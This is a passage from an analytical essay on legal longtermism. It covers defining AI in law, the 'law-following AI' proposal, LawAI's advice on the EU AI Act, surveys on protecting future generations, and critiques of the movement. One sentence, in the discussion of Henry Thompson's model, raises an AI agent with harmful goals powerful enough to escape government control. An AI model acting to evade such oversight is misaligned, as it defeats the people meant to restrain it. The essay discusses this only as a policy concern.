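Any law on dangerous AI has to define what it applies to. Jonas Schuett, a co-author of the agenda, addresses this problem in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations*, which the National Academies included in the same packet. Schuett argues that lawmakers should name the techniques, uses or capabilities that create the risk rather than rely on the term "AI", because existing definitions of AI do not meet the basic requirements for a legal definition.

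This is also difficult. One capability Schuett suggests for future laws is "recursive self-improvement", defined as an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. Read literally, this definition would include a chess program that improves by playing against itself. Schuett also recommends ways to keep definitions up to date, such as expiry dates and scheduled revisions.

LawAI's researchers have since studied thresholds based on compute, the computing power developers use to build and run a system. Lawmakers can use such a threshold to define a "frontier model", one of the most advanced models, without describing what it can do. Compute is easier to measure than a capability, and regulators can block access to the chips that provide it. But developers may find ways to stay below the threshold, and LawAI lists such circumvention among the problems it still wants to solve.

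### Law-following AI

The best-known idea from Legal Frontiers goes back to the agenda's question about using law as a substitute for values. In a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Winter proposed "law-following AI". LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* explains that such agents would refuse both illegal orders and illegal means. For example, a company might lawfully tell an AI agent to win a government contract, and the agent might find that the surest method is to bribe an official. A law-following agent would reject that method even if nobody had told it not to use bribery. The policy proposal is to require this design in some settings.

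In July 2025, Winter gave the European Parliament three arguments for the idea. Laws come from democratic debate, whereas a company chooses its AI's values by itself. When a parliament changes the law, agents could adjust their behavior automatically. An agent that always obeys its user would carry out criminal orders.

The first argument fails in a dictatorship, where law-following agents would help enforce laws against the opposition, much as in the agenda's surveillance scenario. Even in a democracy, the agents would have to interpret laws that judges disagree about, and they would prevent a catastrophe only if the acts that led to it were already illegal.

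Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi have extended the idea to treaties. Two states that distrust each other might agree to use agents that refuse to break a treaty between them, which would make their promises more credible. But each state would need a way to check that the other had not secretly changed its agents.

Henry Thompson, an economist who worked on the problem as a LawAI fellow, is more optimistic about ordinary institutions. In his model, limited budgets and government penalties can lead an AI agent with harmful goals to behave normally, so good institutions can partly replace technical alignment. This seems plausible for agents that governments can catch and punish, but it is much less reassuring about an agent powerful enough to escape them, the case that worries longtermists most.

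### Advising the regulators

LawAI's clearest route to practical influence has been the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Winter advised the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, on the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. The code was published in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. LawAI describes Winter's role but does not say which provisions changed as a result, so it is hard to judge how much difference the advice made.

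LawAI and the University of Cambridge have also begun to publish a legal commentary on the same part of the Act. Two of LawAI's former research scholars joined the AI Office in 2025, and three more alumni were due to follow in 2026. These connections give LawAI's ideas a good chance of reaching the people who apply the law, but they also make it a less independent critic of the rules.

LawAI briefed US congressional staff in 2025 on a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Its researchers argued that the proposal might violate the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate can include in a budget bill. This is conventional legal analysis, and its usefulness does not depend on longtermism.

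LawAI's theme for 2026, "radical optionality", is closer to the agenda. Governments may block useful technology by regulating AI too early or lose control of it by waiting, so LawAI wants to give them the information, staff and legal powers to act once they know more. The agenda had already included the question of what lawyers could do now to make AI easier to govern later, and it suggested public registers of potentially harmful systems.

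### An AI agenda without longtermism

Other legal scholars have reached many of the same questions without appealing to the far future. *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024) is a research agenda published on the legal website Lawfare after a meeting at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. It focuses on large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom", and mentions neither longtermism nor future generations.

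Arbel and colleagues arrange their questions by field of law, which makes it easier for a specialist to find a place to start. A constitutional lawyer might ask whether the government would owe compensation for shutting down a dangerous model in an emergency. An antitrust lawyer might ask whether competing companies could legally agree to pause. They also point out that alignment resembles the familiar legal problem of getting an agent, such as a company director or employee, to serve someone else's interests.

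The two agendas overlap on liability, criminal law, international races and the distribution of AI's benefits. Only the LPP agenda includes the suffering of artificial minds and the idea of saving resources for later generations to spend on governing AI. Longtermism therefore seems to add some unusual questions to AI law, but most of the research is worth doing even without it.

The Lawfare agenda is not entirely independent of LPP, since one of its authors, Noam Kolt, became an LPP research affiliate in 2022. The two groups have since grown closer. In the first five months of 2026, LawAI published Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* and an article on liability for AI agents, *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib. Six of the Lawfare agenda's eight authors have now published work through LawAI.

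## Does public and expert support give lawyers a mandate to act for future people?

Few people have heard of legal longtermism, but Martínez and Winter think that most already agree with it. They surveyed law professors and the American public, and concluded in their Verfassungsblog article that the view is "not merely an esoteric philosophy but rather a democratic mandate". The answers show a lot of goodwill toward future people. But voters usually give a mandate by choosing between options that require them to give something up, and these questions involved no such choice. Future people also can't tell a lawyer what they want, and no survey of living people can solve that problem.

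### What the surveys found

The expert survey covered 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. Riley Harris, who summarized the study for the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 88.6% of them were professors and 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal. The public survey covered more than 1,000 adults in the United States.

Both sets of respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of several groups and how much it should. These groups included people alive now, people in the near future, people in the far future (starting 100 years from now), foreigners, animals, the environment and artificial intelligence.

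Respondents wanted the law to protect people in the far future about two and a half to three times as much as they thought it did. The gap between desired and perceived protection was larger for people in the far future than for any other group respondents rated. Liberals and conservatives among the American public showed the same pattern. Martínez and Winter report similar agreement among the academics, though only about 100 of the 516 were not liberal.

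Respondents wanted the law to protect far-future people roughly as much as they thought it already protected people alive today. The academics also wanted more protection for the living and, as Harris notes, still wanted the law to protect the living more than future people.

The academics also answered a question about standing, the legal right to bring a claim before a court. According to a summary republished by the Environmental Law Institute, 68% saw a reasonable basis in existing law for granting standing to people living up to 100 years from now, and 51% saw one for people living later than that. The figures were 74% for the environment and 59% for animals.

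Courts have been much less receptive, so a professor can see a reasonable basis for a legal argument and still expect it to lose. Harris writes that no court has ever allowed future generations to sue, while the Environmental Law Institute post lists a Philippine case and a Pakistani one as exceptions. They disagree partly about what counts as a suit by future generations. Living children brought the Philippine case for themselves and for generations yet unborn, so it could have gone ahead without the unborn. In the United States, 21 young plaintiffs sued the government over climate change, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that even these living plaintiffs lacked standing.

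### Can law reach that far?

Martínez and Winter also asked the academics whether there are feasible, predictable ways for law to influence the future. The table shows the share who agreed at least somewhat, for law in general and for particular fields.

| | At least 100 years ahead | At least 1,000 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Law in general | 74.5% | 40.9% |
| Environmental law | 86% | 55% |
| Constitutional law | 82% | 43% |
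| Property law | 78% | 44% |
| International law | 77% | 47% |
| Tort law | 73% | 33% |
| Administrative law | 72% | 37% |
| Contract law | 64% | 33% |
| Criminal law | 63% | 32% |

Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. Environmental law is part of law, yet 55% of respondents agreed that environmental law can predictably influence the world in 1,000 years and only 40.9% agreed that law in general can. Harris suggests that the academics underestimated law when thinking about it abstractly. They may equally have had no settled opinion and reacted to the wording. Fewer people answered some of the questions, which could also explain part of the difference.

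Martínez and Winter find it striking that law professors are confident that law can predictably affect the far future, because longtermists themselves worry that such effects can't be predicted. But law professors are experts on how statutes and courts work, and nobody has a track record of predicting a law's effects over a thousand years. The professors' confidence is better evidence about the next century, where they can at least draw on old constitutions and property rules.

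The professors were also least confident about AI, the problem LPP went on to choose. In the survey, 84% agreed that law could influence the long-term future in the area of climate change, compared with 74% for global poverty, 65% for synthetic biology and 56% for AI, the lowest figure of the seven areas. Lawyers who treated these answers as instructions would have to start with climate change. But the professors answered before ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act, so a new survey might well give a different order.

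### Is this a democratic mandate?

Respondents can raise every score without giving anything up. For example, someone might rate the law's current protection of far-future people at 20 and of living people at 55, and want those raised to 55 and 85. This person fits the survey's main pattern but may still oppose any law that burdens living people to benefit future people. To find out, researchers would have to ask what sacrifices the person would accept, such as losing a percentage of income or waiting an extra year for a useful technology.

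The academics did consider one expensive idea, a constitutional rule reserving 1% of GDP for protecting humanity from existential risks. In the United States, that would now be about $300 billion a year. Harris reports that they thought it was among the most promising constitutional measures, along with explicit standing for future generations. But someone can think a measure would help future people without being willing to pay for it.

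The rating questions also leave out extinction, since they concern the welfare of future people and so assume there will be some. Someone can want clean water for the people of 2150 without thinking it would be a loss if nobody were born after 2150. The longtermist case for putting extinction first depends heavily on the judgment that this would be a loss.

The later study *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) comes closer to measuring whether people would give future generations priority. Its participants were 2,938 members of the public in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They widely supported more legal protection for future people, and legal personhood and standing for "some subset" of them. They also favored putting future people's interests ahead of present people's in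 some scenarios about national and international lawmaking.

This is the best evidence that support goes beyond goodwill, and it shows that the support is not limited to English-speaking countries. But respondents expressed that support in some scenarios and may have put the present first in others. The sample also averages fewer than 300 people per country and includes no low-income countries, where people have the most urgent competing needs.

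The academics who replied may also be unrepresentative. Neither Martínez and Winter's Verfassungsblog article nor Harris's summary gives their response rate. If professors who care about future generations were more likely to reply, the results would overstate support among those who didn't. The article does not discuss this possibility or the absence of trade-offs, though it says that people accept the principles "at least on an abstract level".

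Martínez and Winter discuss psychological biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards and failing to respond to the size of a problem. They want laws designed to keep these biases from interfering with people's preference for protecting the future. But suppose a voter gives far-future people a score of 60 and then votes against a tax to protect them. Martínez and Winter would presumably say that bias got in the way of what the voter really wanted. The vote may be the better guide to what the voter wanted, since giving a score didn't commit the voter to paying anything.

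Insensitivity to size also affects the ratings. A respondent who doesn't register the difference between a million people and a trillion will give both the same score, so the scores can't show whether the public accepts the arithmetic behind longtermism.

In their chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, Martínez and Winter claim more cautiously that experts and the public widely endorse the "abstract principles" of legal longtermism, and the surveys support that. A legislator who proposes to protect future people need not expect voters to find the aim absurd, though they may well object to the bill itself.

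### Acting for clients who cannot speak

Even a clear vote by living people would not be a mandate from future people themselves. Voters can decide to spend money on future generations, but that doesn't tell a lawyer what those generations would want. Ordinary clients set the goals of a case, complain when their lawyer ignores them, and can hire someone else. Future people can't do any of this because, as one advocate told Bliss in an interview, they "don't get to chime in because: no time travel".

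Bliss's ethnography of LPP is the most detailed account of how such lawyers deal with this. Bliss joined in the group's daily life and eventually its strategy discussions. Bliss generally agrees with the advocates that existential risk matters, showed them a draft, and admits that good relations with them probably influenced some of the interpretations, so the account is more reliable on what the advocates said than on how well they lived up to it.

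Lawyers have failed their constituents even when those people could object. Bliss cites the legal scholar Derrick Bell, who argued that civil rights lawyers pursued racial integration in schools while many Black families in the South cared more about the quality of the education. LPP's lawyers also expected conflicts with living plaintiffs. A person who sues a dangerous laboratory may want a quick settlement, while the lawyer wants a ruling that will bind laboratories for decades. An internal LPP report warned against sacrificing plaintiffs to the cause.

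Some of the advocates doubted that they could "represent" future people, because a representative has to be able to receive instructions. One preferred to speak of "internal accountability", which comes from the integrity of a lawyer's own moral reasoning and commitment to doing the most good. But with only that kind of accountability, nobody outside the group can tell the lawyer to stop. When Bliss suggested a label based on the astronomical value of future lives, the advocates rejected it, partly because it implied strong longtermism, which most of them were unsure or skeptical about.

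Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, so what we now think is good for future people may look bad to them. In response, the advocates suggested protecting only basic needs, such as survival and a minimum of well-being, which almost anyone would want. They also suggested avoiding irreversible changes, so that later generations can choose for themselves. Preventing extinction or a permanent dictatorship does both.

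The answers are less helpful when the two aims conflict. For example, surveillance could stop terrorists but also help a future dictator. A lawyer then has to decide which danger is greater without being able to consult future people.

Judges would have the same difficulty. *In Dubio Pro Futura*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog post, proposes that courts pick the answer most favorable to humanity's future whenever the law permits several. In a surveillance case, the judge would first have to work out which answer that was. Another post in the same series, *Extratemporal Jurisdiction*, uses the preservation of choice to test when courts may rule on future affairs at all. In this more modest role, judges would need to know less about what future people will value.

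Most of the advocates also felt accountable to people alive today. They sometimes reminded themselves that $5,000 spent on an event about future generations could have saved a child from a preventable illness. Others gave people alive today less say, and one told Bliss that following the values of present humans might be "almost irresponsible", since people are biased against thinking about unlikely disasters and distant generations.

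That view is hard to combine with a democratic mandate, because if the public's judgment about the future is too biased to follow, its support in a survey can't count for much either. Advocates might reply that people are right about the goal and wrong only about the means, which is close to Martínez and Winter's position. But the goal includes how much to sacrifice for the future, which the surveys didn't settle.

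Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed a citizens' panel with an explicit duty to represent future generations, which would be one way to give people other than the advocates a say. Its members would still be guessing what future people would want, but the advocates would have to persuade people who had not chosen the cause.

### A small group of experts or a broad movement?

Future people cannot correct guesses made on their behalf, so it matters more who makes them. Bliss describes LPP as diverse in nationality, with members from Africa, Latin America, Australia, Europe and North America. The wider community was less diverse. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists, 70.5% identified as male and 75.9% as white only. Advocates reported that some diplomats from poorer countries distrusted proposals about existential risk because the idea came from rich countries and seemed to draw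 attention away from their own people's problems.

To broaden interest in longtermism, an LPP member from Kenya led an eleven-week fellowship for about 60 law students in Nairobi. Some at first found the idea "almost ridiculous" given the poverty, hunger and corruption around them. By the end, the fellows rated people in the far future as the cause deserving the most concern, according to the organizer's own survey. This suggests longtermism can appeal to people outside rich countries, but it is weak evidence of what Kenyans in general think, because the students had chosen to spend eleven weeks studying it with a supporter.

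Research on social movements mostly favors combining lawsuits with campaigns to change public opinion. Bliss gives the example of same-sex marriage in the United States. Local campaigns won people over before the Supreme Court ruled in 2015, and this support made a bold decision easier for judges to reach and for the public to accept.

LPP's method made it difficult to build a mass movement. Its members compared problems dispassionately, welcomed dissent and stressed how unsure they were, whereas movements usually grow through strong emotion, a shared identity and somebody to blame. One advocate who had joined protests for criminal justice reform recalled the sense of belonging and "having a clear enemy", but was glad that the existential advocates focused more on reasoning. Many advocates feared that a mass movement would make existential risk a partisan issue or shift its attention to smaller,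 more familiar dangers.

Bliss recommends that the community become more diverse, especially by including people who have lived through injustice and may notice dangers that others miss. The community will probably have to compromise on its culture as it grows, but Bliss wants a core of advocates to keep ranking problems strictly by how much good can be done by working on them. Bliss leaves open how far the community should expand. Social Change Lab, a research organization, had strongly recommended forming protest groups, and activists had held more than a dozen demonstrations about AI safety by the time the article appeared in 2024.

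Relying on both experts and the public seems workable if they do different jobs. Experts can compare the likely effects of two safety rules better than the public can, but they have no special authority over how much living people should give up for future people. A broad movement or an election could help answer that question. LawAI has mostly relied on expertise by advising regulators and legislators, who are at least accountable to voters.

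### Does it neglect people who are suffering now?

Critics have also argued that concern for the far future comes at the expense of today's poor and oppressed. The philosopher Émile Torres warned in *Current Affairs* in 2021 that anyone who counts trillions of possible lives will come to see present suffering as trivial. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, questioned the arithmetic in the *Boston Review* in 2022, including its assumption that it is a loss when happy people are never born.

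The criticism intensified after FTX collapsed. Bliss summarizes the press coverage as accusing advocates of distracting people from existing injustice, perhaps deliberately, to serve the fantasies of billionaire donors. Bliss calls these reactions shallow and inaccurate, and points out that effective altruists still gave more money to global health and poverty than to anything else. That rebuts the claim that the whole movement had abandoned the poor, but it doesn't show that a lawyer at LPP was doing more good than one working on evictions.

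Lawyers have made a related complaint about climate cases. In Verfassungsblog's *The Struggle Is Now* (2025), Luísa Netto warns against using future generations as a "rhetorical shield" that draws attention away from present inequality. An unborn child in Sweden and one in Guinea may have little in common, and grouping them as "future generations" hides their differences. It can also make climate change sound like a problem for later, although it is already hurting people, the poor most of all.

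In *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, Pinto e Netto (2026) argues, with a focus on constitutional law, mainly against the idea that future people hold legal rights today. Pinto e Netto argues that courts could not tell who holds these rights or how to weigh them against the rights of the living. Almost anything a government did might violate somebody's rights, and each generation would have to restrict itself for the next without end. The question remains open in some courts. In March 2026 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights was considering whether human rights law can protect future generations from climate harm, as Verfassungsblog reported.

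Legal longtermists can accept much of this. A safety law for AI or laboratories places duties on companies and doesn't require giving rights to future people. Netto also accepts that treating present and future generations as one group may make sense in extreme cases "such as planetary survival", which would include existential risks. The warning about inequality is harder to dismiss, because a law can protect humanity's survival and still place most of the burden on people who are already badly off.

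Advocates mainly reply that catastrophes would also hurt people alive today, and would do so unequally. An internal LPP report noted that people with resources can often avoid or reduce the harm where they live. In a severe pandemic, for example, a rich family can isolate itself and pay for good care, while a cleaner has to keep going to work. Preventing the pandemic would therefore protect the poor.

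This reply shows that the two concerns overlap, but critics can still ask whether the same money would do more for living people if spent elsewhere. Bliss cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that health programs in Guinea save a life for about $4,500. At that price, the $1.1 million that LPP spent in 2022 could have saved about 240 people. To do as much good for people alive today, LPP would have had to lower the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion of us by about 3 in 100 million.

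Such a small reduction in risk may be easy to achieve, but nobody can measure it or rule out that a badly designed law would raise the risk by as much. The comparison also assumes that LPP's donors would otherwise have paid for health care in Guinea. Its lawyers might not have worked for the poor either, since effective altruists used to advise law students to take highly paid jobs and give the money away.

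Unequal harm is a better reason to prevent disasters that some people would survive than to prevent extinction, which would kill rich and poor alike. A lawyer concerned mainly with inequality would therefore have good reason to work on pandemics, the problem LPP favored before it turned to AI.
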